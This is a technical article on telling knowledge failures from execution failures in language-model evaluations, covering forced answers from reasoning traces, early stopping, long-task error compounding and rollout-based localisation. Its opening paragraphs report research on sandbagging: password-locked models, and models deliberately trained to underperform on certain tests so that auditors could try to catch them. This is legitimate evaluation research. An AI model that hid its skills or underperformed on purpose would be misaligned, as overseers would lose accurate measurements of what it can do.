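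The number of training examples needed is not enough to show whether training taught a skill or brought it out. The password-locked models needed hundreds of examples on MMLU even though they already had the skill, so a rule that counted training on more than 50 examples as teaching would have misclassified them. A better test is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If that model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. The two models should be equally good at learning, since a smaller one might improve less just because it learns more slowly.

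*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) shows why a comparison is needed. One team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests, and a second team tried to identify which ones did. A single correct demonstration restored full performance in every underperforming model, but it also improved some of the honest ones. Even with this method, the second team classified only two of the five models correctly. An honest model's improvement could still reveal an execution failure, since one demonstration is unlikely to have taught the whole skill, but it was not evidence of concealment.

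Training on unrelated material is a more direct control, because it cannot supply the missing facts. Researchers have used it to check *unlearning*, which is training meant to remove dangerous knowledge. Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, found that training on unrelated data almost completely restored the models' earlier performance, so the two unlearning methods they studied had mostly hidden the knowledge. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) reports recovering at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts from the original training for every method tested, as long as the unlearning had left other skills intact. When Greenblatt and colleagues trained locked models on the weak model's own poor answers, which could hardly have taught the skill, accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks.

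Training on unrelated data does not always bring out a skill. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on demonstrations from tests where it already performed as well as it could did not restore its performance on the other tests. The training data may have to come from the same kind of task, with different items. An evaluator testing Gemma on the Volvo B58 could train it on the makers of other vehicles. But if those vehicles had names like "Scania K320", Gemma might learn to repeat the first word of the name and answer "Volvo" without knowing who makes the bus. The training and test items should therefore include products whose names do not mention their makers.

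## Measuring how often reasoning models abandon a correct answer

A model that reasons in writing can reach the right answer partway through and still end with a wrong one. Researchers find these cases by cutting a *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes before its final answer, at many points and making the model answer from each one. The method applies early exit to written steps instead of layers, and it needs no access to hidden states.

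1. Let the model answer a question normally and save the trace.
2. Cut the trace at intervals, such as every line break or every 512 tokens.
3. At each cut, keep the text so far, add words that end the reasoning and open an answer, and let the model complete them.
4. Score each of these *forced answers* and compare it with the final answer.

For the third step, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced an answer by adding the sentence "Oh, I suddenly got the answer to the whole problem" and the start of an answer box. They also forced an answer before the model had reasoned at all. They call any reasoning after a correct forced answer overthinking, which is *verbose* if the final answer is also correct and *harmful* if it is wrong.

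In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five reasoning models generated 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. That answer could be right or wrong, so the figure measures wasted reasoning rather than harm to accuracy. The tokens can be identified as wasted only in hindsight, because the same kind of checking that changes nothing in one trace may correct a mistake in another.

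Forcing a model to answer can produce an answer it would not have given otherwise. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026), in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, cut the reasoning short in 160 cases without adding text asking for an answer. In 69% of cases, the model gave no answer within 220 tokens and tended to keep reasoning. When it did answer, its answer and the forced answer were either both correct or both incorrect about 86% of the time.

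Forced answers can also repeat whatever answer appeared last in the trace. At 90 points where a model had a correct answer, Zhou and colleagues inserted a statement that a recheck had produced a specific wrong answer. Answers forced immediately afterwards were correct 32% of the time and matched the inserted wrong answer 64% of the time. But when the model could continue reasoning, it ended with the correct answer 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the inserted statement.

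### Stopping at the first correct answer

Caldarella and colleagues tested five models that reason about images and text on six sets of questions about diagrams, mathematics and general visual understanding. They also tested two models on text alone, using GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, and the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. For each trace, they found the first cut where the forced answer was correct, then calculated how accurate the model would be if it always stopped there. Nobody could use this rule in practice, because it requires already knowing the correct answer.

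These are some of the results (accuracy in %):

| Model | Questions | No reasoning | Full reasoning | Stopping at the first correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VL-Rethinker | AI2D (science diagrams) | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.7 |
| MM-Eureka | MathVista | 67.9 | 72.8 | 82.4 |
| R1-VL | MathVerse | 26.2 | 52.8 | 68.5 |
| Qwen3 | GPQA | 37.0 | 55.8 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3 | AIME 2025 | 25.0 | 58.3 | 91.7 |

On the image questions, stopping at the first correct answer raised accuracy by nearly 10 points on average, more than training the models to reason had. Caldarella and colleagues summarise the gain as up to 21%, though accuracy on the AIME rose by 33 points. They conclude that the models are limited by when they stop as well as by how well they reason.

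The ideal stopping rule corrects every question with harmful overthinking and changes no others. Its gain in accuracy must therefore equal the share of those questions, so the gain is not separate evidence of harm. Both numbers depend on whether a single correct forced answer shows that the model had the answer.

Caldarella and colleagues also had another model compare the last correct cut with the end of the trace in 4,842 harmful cases. It attributed most of the failures to misread images and faulty logic, and few to arithmetic. In one case, the model being evaluated correctly answered that krill would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web. It then switched to herring, although it explained that herring would increase. The comparison helps describe the later mistakes, but it doesn't show that the earlier correct answers were more than guesses, because any trace that ends wrong is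 likely to contain a mistake somewhere.

### How a guess can look like an abandoned answer

Suppose a model knows nothing and guesses independently among four options at each of $k$ points, the last of which is its final answer. The chance that it is right at least once is $1 - 0.75^k$. The chance that it is right at some point and wrong at the end is

$$0.75 - 0.75^k$$

With ten points, the model is right at least once 94% of the time, and an ideal stopping rule would raise its accuracy from 25% to that level. It would count as having abandoned a correct answer 69% of the time.

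Forced answers from neighbouring cuts are based on nearly the same text, so ten cuts give fewer than ten independent guesses. But even with three independent guesses, the model would count as abandoning a correct answer 33% of the time.

Qwen3's GPQA result is about the size that guessing could produce. Its final answer was wrong on 44.2% of questions, and in half of those cases at least one forced answer had been right. Two independent guesses before the final answer would include the correct option 44% of the time, and three would include it 58% of the time. The traces averaged more than 120 steps, and the model was forced to answer after each one, so two or three changes of guess per trace are plausible.

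Caldarella and colleagues reply that harmful overthinking was more common on free-form questions than on multiple-choice ones, with rates of 0.24 and 0.11. If lucky guesses were the main cause, the rate should be at least as high on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. The AIME result supports them. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so even 372 independent guesses, about one for each step in Qwen3's average trace, would include the right number only 31% of the time. Yet a correct forced answer appeared in 80% of the traces that ended wrong. (The competition has only 30 problems a year, and a trace that ran out of tokens before giving an answer could also count as an abandonment.)

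This is a good argument against guessing as the only cause, but it does not show how much of the 0.11 comes from luck. The two formats also contained different questions, and harder questions tend to produce longer traces and more wrong final answers, which creates more chances to record an abandonment in either format. Some free-form answers are also easy to guess, such as the number of bricks in one of the researchers' examples, where a model changed its count from 6 to 5.

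When the measurement was repeated for one model and one benchmark with different random seeds, ranking the questions by their first correct cut gave much the same order each time. Pure guessing would not produce that agreement, but it could come mostly from easy questions that the model answers correctly at once, even if the abandoned answers were luck.

A more direct control would be to check, for each GPQA trace that ended in a wrong answer, how often the forced answers included each of the other two wrong options. If those options appeared as often as the correct one, the correct option's appearance would not be evidence that Qwen3 had known the answer.

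### The answer now and the answer at the end

Zhou and colleagues measured the harm differently, by comparing two probabilities at the same point in a trace. The *commitment*, $\pi_t$, is the chance that an answer forced at point $t$ is correct. The *verdict*, $\Phi_t$, is the chance that the final answer will be correct if the model continues. Stopping at that point changes expected accuracy by

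$$\pi_t - \Phi_t$$

Two reasoning traces can each have a 50% chance of ending correctly, even though an immediate answer would be right 75% of the time in the first and 25% in the second. Stopping would raise accuracy in the first trace but lower it in the second. Even an accurate probe can't show when to stop if it predicts only whether the final answer will be correct, because it would give both traces the same score. That score already includes the harm that further reasoning is likely to do, so on average it doesn't fall as the harm occurs.

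The researchers tested a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on problems from MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics questions. They forced the model to answer every 512 tokens and selected the point of the first correct answer in each trace, provided it came within 2,048 tokens. They selected 379 points this way, without looking at how the traces ended, and sampled four new continuations from each.

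Continuing to reason lowered accuracy by an average of 3.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 5.2). All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 of the 379 points, and at least two of the four lost it at only 13 points.

The losses were also concentrated in particular problems. In a separate run with eight new traces for each of 367 problems, 3.4% of traces had an early correct answer and a wrong final one. The ten worst problems produced 40% of these cases. If every problem had carried the same risk, about 89 problems would have had at least one case, but only 57 did.

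Even the 3.6 points may slightly overstate how much knowledge the model lost. The researchers forced each answer by taking the most likely tokens, so an answer the model was unsure of still counted as fully correct. They also sampled 16 immediate answers for each of the 12 points whose original traces had ended in a wrong answer, and on average only 80% were right.

Zhou and colleagues then tested an ideal rule that stops at the first correct check, much like the rule of Caldarella and colleagues. It raised accuracy from 77.3% to 79.1% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, and from 77.5% to 80.0% for a 7-billion-parameter version. Each gain comes from only two traces, out of 110 for the smaller model and 80 for the larger, so the confidence intervals run from zero to about 4.5 points and 6.2 points, respectively. The rule's larger benefit was cutting token use by 39%.

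### Why accuracy can fall as traces get longer

Researchers often plot accuracy against the number of reasoning tokens and find that accuracy declines after a certain length. The decline can look like harmful overthinking even if no answer gets worse, because models finish easy problems in fewer tokens. Here is a made-up example with six easy problems and four hard ones.

| Tokens so far | Easy problems | Hard problems | Accuracy among unfinished traces | Accuracy over all ten |
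|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6 of 6 correct, all unfinished | 1 of 4 correct, all unfinished | 7 of 10 (70%) | 70% |
| 2,000 | 6 of 6 correct, all finished | 2 of 4 correct, all unfinished | 2 of 4 (50%) | 80% |

One answer improved and none got worse, but accuracy among the unfinished traces fell by 20 points.

To separate the two effects, let $M(T)$ be the accuracy of traces that are unfinished after $T$ tokens. Let $R(T)$ be the accuracy at the same moment of only those traces that will still be unfinished at a later time $T'$. Then

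$$M(T') - M(T) = [M(T') - R(T)] + [R(T) - M(T)]$$

The first bracket measures how answers change over time within the same traces. The second measures the effect of losing the traces that finish. In the example, the hard problems improve from 25% to 50%, which adds 25 points, while losing the easy ones subtracts 45.

Zhou and colleagues found this pattern in real traces. Between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, accuracy among the 7B model's unfinished traces fell by 4.4 points. Answers in the traces that continued improved by 20.0 points, but other traces finished and left the group, which lowered the average by 24.4 points. Answers also improved over this range in every other model they tested. When they let the 1.5B model continue to 16,384 tokens, the estimated improvement after the first 4,096 was 7.9 points, but the interval included zero, so very long traces might do some harm.

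This effect can't explain the main results in *Thinking Past the Answer*, because those compare each trace with itself. But it may explain the paper's finding that the chance of remaining correct falls to about 20% roughly 100 steps after the first correct answer. The image traces averaged only about 17 steps, so very few could have continued that long, and those that did were probably on unusually difficult questions. Overall, about 87% of the traces that were ever correct also ended with a correct answer.

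### What early-stopping methods achieve

A practical stopping rule has to work without the answer key. Some methods stop when several forced answers agree, some when the model gives its answer a high probability, and others use a probe on the hidden states. Min and colleagues' method, PUMA, waits for a step that repeats the one before it, then stops if the forced answer stays the same at the next repetition and the model remains confident. A fallback rule stops long traces that keep repeating themselves. Across five models and five benchmarks, PUMA used 26.2% fewer tokens with about the same accuracy. This saving is well below the 41–52% estimated in hindsight, because confirming that an answer has settled sometimes requires a later check.

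*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, November 2026) compared ten such methods on five open models and eight benchmarks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, coding and factual accuracy. It ran every method on the same saved traces and counted the tokens each one used for checking. No method was consistently best. The one that best preserved accuracy saved few tokens, and several others lost many correct answers. With gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, PUMA scored 79.9% on the mathematics and science questions, compared with 82.4% for full reasoning. With Qwen3.5-4B, it scored 65.1%, compared with 80.2%. The researchers had reused PUMA's original detector, which may not suit newer models.

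Most methods failed mainly by stopping before the model had reached a reliable answer, and less often through harmful overthinking. An evaluator who shortens a model's reasoning to keep it from abandoning correct answers could therefore cause more knowledge failures than they prevent execution failures, though the new failures would come from the evaluator's limit on reasoning.

Nguyen and colleagues also calculated how accurate the models would be if the best of 12 token budgets were chosen for each question. This raised gpt-oss-20b's score on mathematics and science from 82.4% to 89.4%, and R1-Qwen3-8B's score on the two factual tests from 54.0% to 73.0%. The 19-point gain is weaker evidence of knowledge, because one of the factual tests has only two possible answers and the other is multiple-choice. Guessing 12 times on a two-option question would almost always produce at least one correct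 answer.

Another of their tests corrects for some of this luck. They chose random cuts and sampled eight answers at each to estimate accuracy there. For every pair of cuts in a trace, they measured how far accuracy fell from the earlier to the later one, counting any rise as zero. They then subtracted the average fall that sampling noise would produce if accuracy never truly declined. The remaining fall was 1.2 points on average, and 3.6 points for gpt-oss-20b on TruthfulQA.

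Models do abandon some correct answers, but the average loss is small. The correction accounts for sampling luck at a given cut, but not for a consistent guess that happens to be right at one cut and changes by the next. On one TruthfulQA question, gpt-oss-20b first marked both A and B as correct and later chose B, which was wrong. Its early success may have depended on which of the two it gave when forced to choose.

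The forced answer can also change while the written conclusion stays the same. Nguyen and colleagues examined 40 traces in detail, including 14 where the forced answers changed from correct to wrong and stayed wrong. The model visibly dropped an earlier answer in only four of these 14. It kept the same choice in writing in seven, and the other three were unclear. "Abandoning" a correct answer is therefore often a poor description of these traces.

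### Why the estimates differ

The average gain from ideal stopping is nearly 10 points in one of the two main studies and about 2 in the other. Both studies use nearly the same ideal stopping rule, so the difference must come mainly from the models, the questions or how the researchers checked the answers.

Model size doesn't seem to matter much within the range tested. On the same 262 problems, Zhou and colleagues found that the 1.5B and 7B models each abandoned nine correct answers. Even without images, Qwen3 abandoned correct answers on 22% of GPQA questions. Images could still make a difference, since a model can misread a picture on a second look.

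The type of question appears to matter more. Nguyen and colleagues measured how often forced answers were wrong after an earlier one had been right. The table gives the lowest and highest rates among their five models.

| Benchmark | Type of answer | Later answers wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | free text | 1.6–5.2 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | free text | 1.4–7.8 |
| AIME 2026 | free text | 0.8–9.6 |
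| LiveCodeBench | program | 8.3–17.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions) | multiple choice | 6.0–13.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond | multiple choice | 6.0–19.5 |
| TruthfulQA | multiple choice | 10.1–16.9 |
| HaluEval (factual accuracy) | two options | 3.1–20.6 |

The MATH500 rates are close to the 3.6-point loss that Zhou and colleagues found on the same benchmark, so their figure may be typical of mathematics but underestimate the loss in other subjects. Free-text mathematics mostly has lower rates than multiple choice here, whereas *Thinking Past the Answer* reports the opposite. Programs have high rates even though they have no fixed options, so the answer format alone can't explain the results.

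Difficulty doesn't fully explain how often models abandon correct answers either. The 1.5B model solved only 48.8% of problems from OlympiadBench, a harder set, yet it abandoned a correct answer in just 3.8% of traces. On the 2024 AIME, Zhou and colleagues found no abandoned answers in 120 traces, but only 12 of those traces had an early correct answer, so the true rate among such traces could still be as high as about 25%.

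How often the researchers checked must also have contributed, because extra checks can add abandoned answers to the count but never remove them. When Zhou and colleagues rechecked 240 traces every 256 tokens instead of every 512, the number of abandoned answers rose from five to seven. For the 7B model, checking every 1,024 tokens instead of every 512 reduced the number from nine to three. Zhou and colleagues made at most eight checks per trace in their main experiments, while Caldarella and colleagues forced an answer after every step, which meant hundreds of checks in Qwen3's AIME traces.

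Unfinished traces can change the result even more. In an early version of their experiment, Zhou and colleagues continued from the 12 points whose original traces had ended wrong, and counted a continuation as wrong if it ran out of tokens without answering. Only 16% of continuations succeeded. When they forced an answer at the end, 50% did, although this version also allowed fewer tokens. Many apparent losses were continuations that had run out of tokens before the model answered.

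Repeated sampling can separate these possibilities for a single question. Zhou and colleagues' data include three problems where one forced answer was correct and the original trace ended wrong:

| Problem number | Immediate answers correct | Continuations correct | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13 of 16 | 0 of 8 | Further reasoning reliably loses the answer |
| 9 | 6 of 16 | 1 of 8 | The model was never sure of the answer |
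| 493 | 16 of 16 | 8 of 8 | The original trace was an unlucky sample |

Problems 128 and 493 are clear execution failures, but stopping early would help with problem 128, while sampling again would be enough for problem 493. Whether problem 9 is an execution failure depends on how often an immediate answer must be right before the evaluator counts it as knowledge. Sampling continuations from more cuts in the same trace would help locate the step where the solution went wrong.

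## Finding the failed step in long solutions

A model can be very good at every step of a long task and still usually fail the task. Suppose each step is correct with probability $p$, errors are independent, and one mistake ruins the result. A task of $t$ steps then succeeds with probability $p^t$. At 99% reliability per step, a model completes a 100-step task 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it does so 90% of the time.

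Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this formula around to give the longest task that a model completes with success rate $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

A model that is 99% reliable on each step can complete a 69-step task with a 50% success rate. At 99.9% reliability, the task can be 693 steps long. A test of single steps would hardly show the difference, although the second model can handle tasks ten times as long.

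### When errors do not simply multiply

The formula doesn't hold if the model corrects its mistakes. A model that makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten has an effective error rate of 0.1%, so it completes 100 steps correctly about 90% of the time.

When errors cluster, a model's average reliability per step doesn't determine how often it solves the whole problem. If reliability averages 99% over 100 steps, the success rate can be anywhere from 0%, if the model gets the same step wrong in every attempt, to 99%, if all its mistakes fall in one attempt out of a hundred.

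The error rate can also change during a solution. It may rise as earlier mistakes accumulate in the context. It may also appear to fall because the attempts most prone to error end early. Similarly, the average for a group of reasoning traces changes as easy problems drop out.

Besides having more steps, long tasks often have vaguer goals, call for more specialised knowledge, and require the model to divide its time sensibly. A failure on an eight-hour task may therefore be a knowledge failure that one-minute tasks would not have exposed. To test execution alone, an evaluator has to give the model a clear goal, the knowledge it needs, and a plan for dividing its time.

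### Supplying the knowledge and the plan

Sinha and colleagues isolate execution with a simple task. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total. Since the model is given both the knowledge (the dictionary) and the plan (the sequence of words), it only has to carry out the plan.

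The researchers first gave Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models one word per turn and asked for the new total without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per turn would produce that result.

The first turn is an easy baseline, because the total starts at zero and the model has nothing to add. But the researchers also tested lookup and addition separately, and the models were much more accurate on each than on the two combined. The errors on the combined task are therefore execution failures, and larger models made fewer of them even though the task required no extra knowledge.

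Accuracy also fell from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, controlling what share were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the earlier answers are correct, any decline since the first turn must come from the length of the context. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they also got worse when it contained errors.

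The scoring could exaggerate this effect because it checks only the change from the previous total, so a model that noticed an error and returned to the true total would be marked wrong. Such corrections are unlikely here because, without written reasoning, none of the models could reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn, let alone a hundred.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. Deleting older turns from the context helped models that answered directly. The researchers also asked models that reasoned in writing to recheck the earlier total first. This helped Gemma 3 in the early turns but made its later decline sharper, and it hardly changed Qwen3's results.

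The researchers then looked for the largest number of words a model could handle in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy.

| Model (2025) | Words in one turn | Implied reliability per word |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

The last column uses the formula for independent errors, so it is only a rough guide, but it shows how a gap of 0.04 points per step could account for a fivefold difference in length.

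It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in realistic work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning, in that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake. But an agent with a false belief about the task would also repeat its mistakes, even if its earlier outputs had no influence on it.

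### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, whose results many readers took as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. They gave models four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the model moves a stack of $n$ disks between three pegs, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n - 1$ moves, and the model had to list them all.

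Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved small puzzles, but their accuracy fell to almost zero on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that size, they began writing shorter reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi or for a checker-jumping puzzle made no real difference. The researchers concluded that the models might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

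Lawsen (2025) blamed the test in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted largely by Claude Opus. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under rules about who may be left with whom. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. Lawsen also estimated that each Hanoi move takes about 10 tokens, so listing the moves for 13 disks would exceed the 64,000 tokens available. Some models had written that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves Hanoi with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a precise estimate.

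Shojaee and colleagues then dropped the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks, but they defended the main result. In the eight-disk puzzle, which takes 255 moves, the first error typically came around move 40. Leaving out later moves to save space would not explain an error that early. They also ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature 0 to check whether unlucky sampling had caused the failures. It still collapsed, slightly sooner than before.

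Small independent errors don't fully explain the Hanoi results either, because the risk of a mistake per move must have grown with the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, almost every time. If a constant error rate had put the first mistake around move 40, roughly half of its five-disk attempts would have contained a mistake too.

The models' failure to benefit from the algorithm, which Shojaee and colleagues present as a surprising weakness, is some of the best evidence about its cause. If the models had lacked a plan, supplying one should have helped. Sinha and colleagues make a similar point, that the models evidently knew the plan because they followed it correctly for many moves. The zeros in the original results therefore had several causes:

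| Puzzle | Evidence | Most likely classification |
|---|---|---|
| River Crossing, six or more pairs | No solution exists | Fault in the test |
| Hanoi, 13 or more disks | The list exceeds the token limit | Fault in the test |
| Hanoi, eight to ten disks | Early faulty moves, but models can write a program for 15 disks | Execution failure |
| River Crossing, three pairs | Solvable in 11 moves, but the model goes wrong around move 4 | Unclear |

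Neither length nor impossibility can explain the errors in the last row. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger versions of this puzzle are rare on the web, so the models may have seen few examples. If so, these errors could be knowledge failures.

### Where newer models fail

Later models still fail on long puzzles when they can't use tools. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, tested Gemini 3 Pro Preview, GPT-5 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles and again found abrupt drops, often of more than 50%. They argue that a model using a real algorithm would decline gradually, so a sudden collapse suggests that the model relies on brittle shortcuts.

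A sharp drop in accuracy as disks are added to the Tower of Hanoi doesn't show that a model lacks the right algorithm, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that follows the right algorithm with 99% reliability per move would solve five disks 73% of the time, seven disks 28% and nine disks 0.6%.

Other 2026 results are more favourable to the models. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Gemini 3.0 Pro succeeds at Blocksworld, a block-stacking puzzle much like one of Apple's four. It uses more reasoning tokens in line with the plan's length and reasons through the blocks in order, which suggests that it carries out a procedure step by step.

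*Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tests GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems with adjustable reasoning depth. Without tools, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 10 of 10 problems at depth 15 and Opus 4.8 solved 6 of 10, but each solved only 3 of 100 at depth 127. If the risk of error is the same at every level, a 60% success rate at depth 15 predicts about 1% at depth 127, so compounding errors are enough to explain Opus's decline, though ten problems give only a rough estimate of the starting rate. When the models could write and run code, they succeeded in 44 of 50 attempts.

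*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) gives the most detailed account of where such errors occur. They put the best strategy in the prompt and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh context that contained only the current position, so that the model's earlier mistakes could not influence it through its history. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini made errors on at most 8% of attempts at any step. When errors are this rare and evenly spread, asking several times and taking a vote removes nearly all of them. Another team had already used this approach to complete a Hanoi puzzle of about a million moves without a mistake.

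In the Checkers Jumping puzzle, rows of red and blue checkers have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Most steps had almost no errors, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 got a few steps wrong more than half the time, usually by losing or adding a checker when copying a long row of identical letters. Voting makes such an error more likely, because the wrong answer is the most common one. With 13 checkers on each side, o4-mini never solved the puzzle by voting on single steps.

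Pushkin and Abbé then had the models predict eight steps ahead from several neighbouring positions, and combined the overlapping predictions. This raised o4-mini's success rate on the same puzzle from 0% to 76%. At GPT-5.2's hardest step in a larger puzzle, the model was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, but 100% of the time when it started two steps earlier and worked forward. The model could do the step, so the errors were execution failures, although repeating the question would never have revealed this.

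### Sorting wrong solutions with rollouts

A simulator can identify the first faulty move in a puzzle, but most mathematical solutions have no equivalent check. An evaluator can instead use the model itself to sample *rollouts*, which are fresh continuations from a chosen point in a solution. If many rollouts that start after step 3 reach the right answer and none that start after step 4 do, step 4 probably ruined the solution.

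In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) applied this to Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each model made at least four attempts at 35,854 hard mathematics problems. The researchers cut every wrong solution into steps of at least 400 tokens and sampled eight rollouts from the start, from steps 1 and 2, and from every second step after that. They repeated some measurements with 16 rollouts.

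If $V_t$ is the share of rollouts from step $t$ that end correctly, the best value still to come is

$$V_t^* = \max_{t' \ge t} V_{t'}$$

The solution counts as lost at the first step where $V_t^*$ is 0.1 or less. Taking the maximum over later steps prevents one unlucky batch of rollouts from deciding the matter. These made-up solutions show the three possible results, with the number of successful rollouts out of eight at each point:

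| Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 4 | Step 6 | Step 8 | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Capability gap |
| 5 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | Lost at one step (step 6) |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | Near miss |

In the second solution, half of the rollouts from step 4 still succeed, so step 2 did not rule out a correct answer. No rollouts start from step 5, so the failure could have occurred in step 5 or step 6.

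The two models had similar shares of each type (in % of wrong solutions):

| Type | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | 55.6 | 53.2 |
| Lost at one step | 39 | 38 |
| Near miss | 5 | 9 |

On this test, a little under half of the failures were execution failures, because the model could still reach the answer from some point in its own solution. After a near miss, the model can simply try again, but if one step derailed the solution, it should go back to a point before that step, because continuing will almost certainly fail.

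These labels depend heavily on the sampling. If the model's true success rate from some point is 5%, eight independent rollouts all fail 66% of the time. The evaluator would then see no sign that the model can solve the problem from there, even though 100 attempts would almost certainly produce a correct answer. If one of the eight succeeds, the measured rate is 12.5%, which is enough to count the solution as recoverable.

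Checking many points makes a lucky success more likely. With a true success rate of 5% at each of ten points, at least one rollout would succeed somewhere 98% of the time. The solution would then not be labeled a "capability gap", and the first point after the last lucky success could be recorded as the place where it was lost. The extra rounds of 16 rollouts reduce this problem because they require more than one success. But in most of the solutions lost at one step, the best remaining success rate was already low just before that step, so in many of them the step may have made little difference.

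The token limit could push the results the other way, since many of Zhou and colleagues' failed continuations had run out of tokens. Each rollout here stopped after 4,096 tokens, while the original attempts had up to 16,000, so some "capability gaps" may be problems the model can solve with more tokens. Counting how many of these problems the model solved in at least one of its other full attempts would be a simple check.

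Subhnil and colleagues also had two sets of rollouts for some of the 4B model's solutions. Of the 815 solutions classified as lost at one step based on one set, 84 fell into a different category based on the other, nearly always capability gap. The located step is the one after which the model rarely succeeds, so even a reliably located step may not contain an error. It could be a valid but unhelpful choice of method, and an earlier step could contain a plain mistake that the model usually corrects.

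### Can a probe find the failed step?

Rollouts take a lot of compute, so Subhnil and colleagues tested whether probes on the hidden states could replace them. One probe, trained to predict whether a solution is correct, had an AUC of 0.81 for both models. But it rated 81% of the 8B model's solutions that were lost at one step as more likely right than wrong, compared with 47% of the model's near misses. A probe trained on rollout results instead of final answers ranked the two types in the opposite order, so such a ranking reflects the probe's training as much as the model.

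The researchers compared probes for locating the failed step with a rule that uses only the solution's length. Solutions tend to fail late, at a median of 70–75% of the way through, so the rule places the failure at the same fraction of every solution. For the 4B model, the rule was within two steps of the failed step 46.9% of the time. A probe trained for this task averaged 46.3% and did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. For the 8B model, the only probe tested scored 42.9%, compared with 50.3% for the rule.

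No single probe located the failed step better than the length rule, but the hidden states may still contain information about its location. An average of five probes beat the rule by 2.6 points under one of two training settings. Because of a processing error, about half of the solutions had an earlier step's hidden state in place of the final step's. And if the rollout labels are often off by several steps, even a perfect probe would score poorly against them.

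### Reading the steps themselves

An evaluator can also check whether the written steps are correct, which works best when a program can verify them. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* does this with the Novel Operator Test, in which models evaluate chains of logical operators, such as "exclusive or", that have been given unfamiliar names. At a depth of seven operators, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, all after correct reasoning. On chains that mixed operators, its reasoning was correct in 17 of the 19 cases where its answer was wrong.

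These are unusually clear execution failures, because the model had written down everything it needed. A mistake would be harder to detect if the model still reached the right result, which can easily happen because a logical chain has only two possible results.

At a depth of only two, the errors instead came from models giving a short answer from memory without working through the operators, and extra support for the reasoning raised accuracy by 62 points. At depth seven, where the models already reasoned in full, the intervention added 8 to 30 points and left no errors in 300 problems, which puts the true error rate below about 1% at 95% confidence.

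Most reasoning has no such checker. *Right Answers, Wrong Reasons* uses a second model as a judge on ConceptARC, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from examples. The solver attempted 160 puzzles three times each, and the judge scored whether its reasoning showed an understanding of the rule, regardless of whether its answer was correct. In 38% of the 480 attempts, either the answer was correct but the judge found the reasoning wrong, or the reverse.

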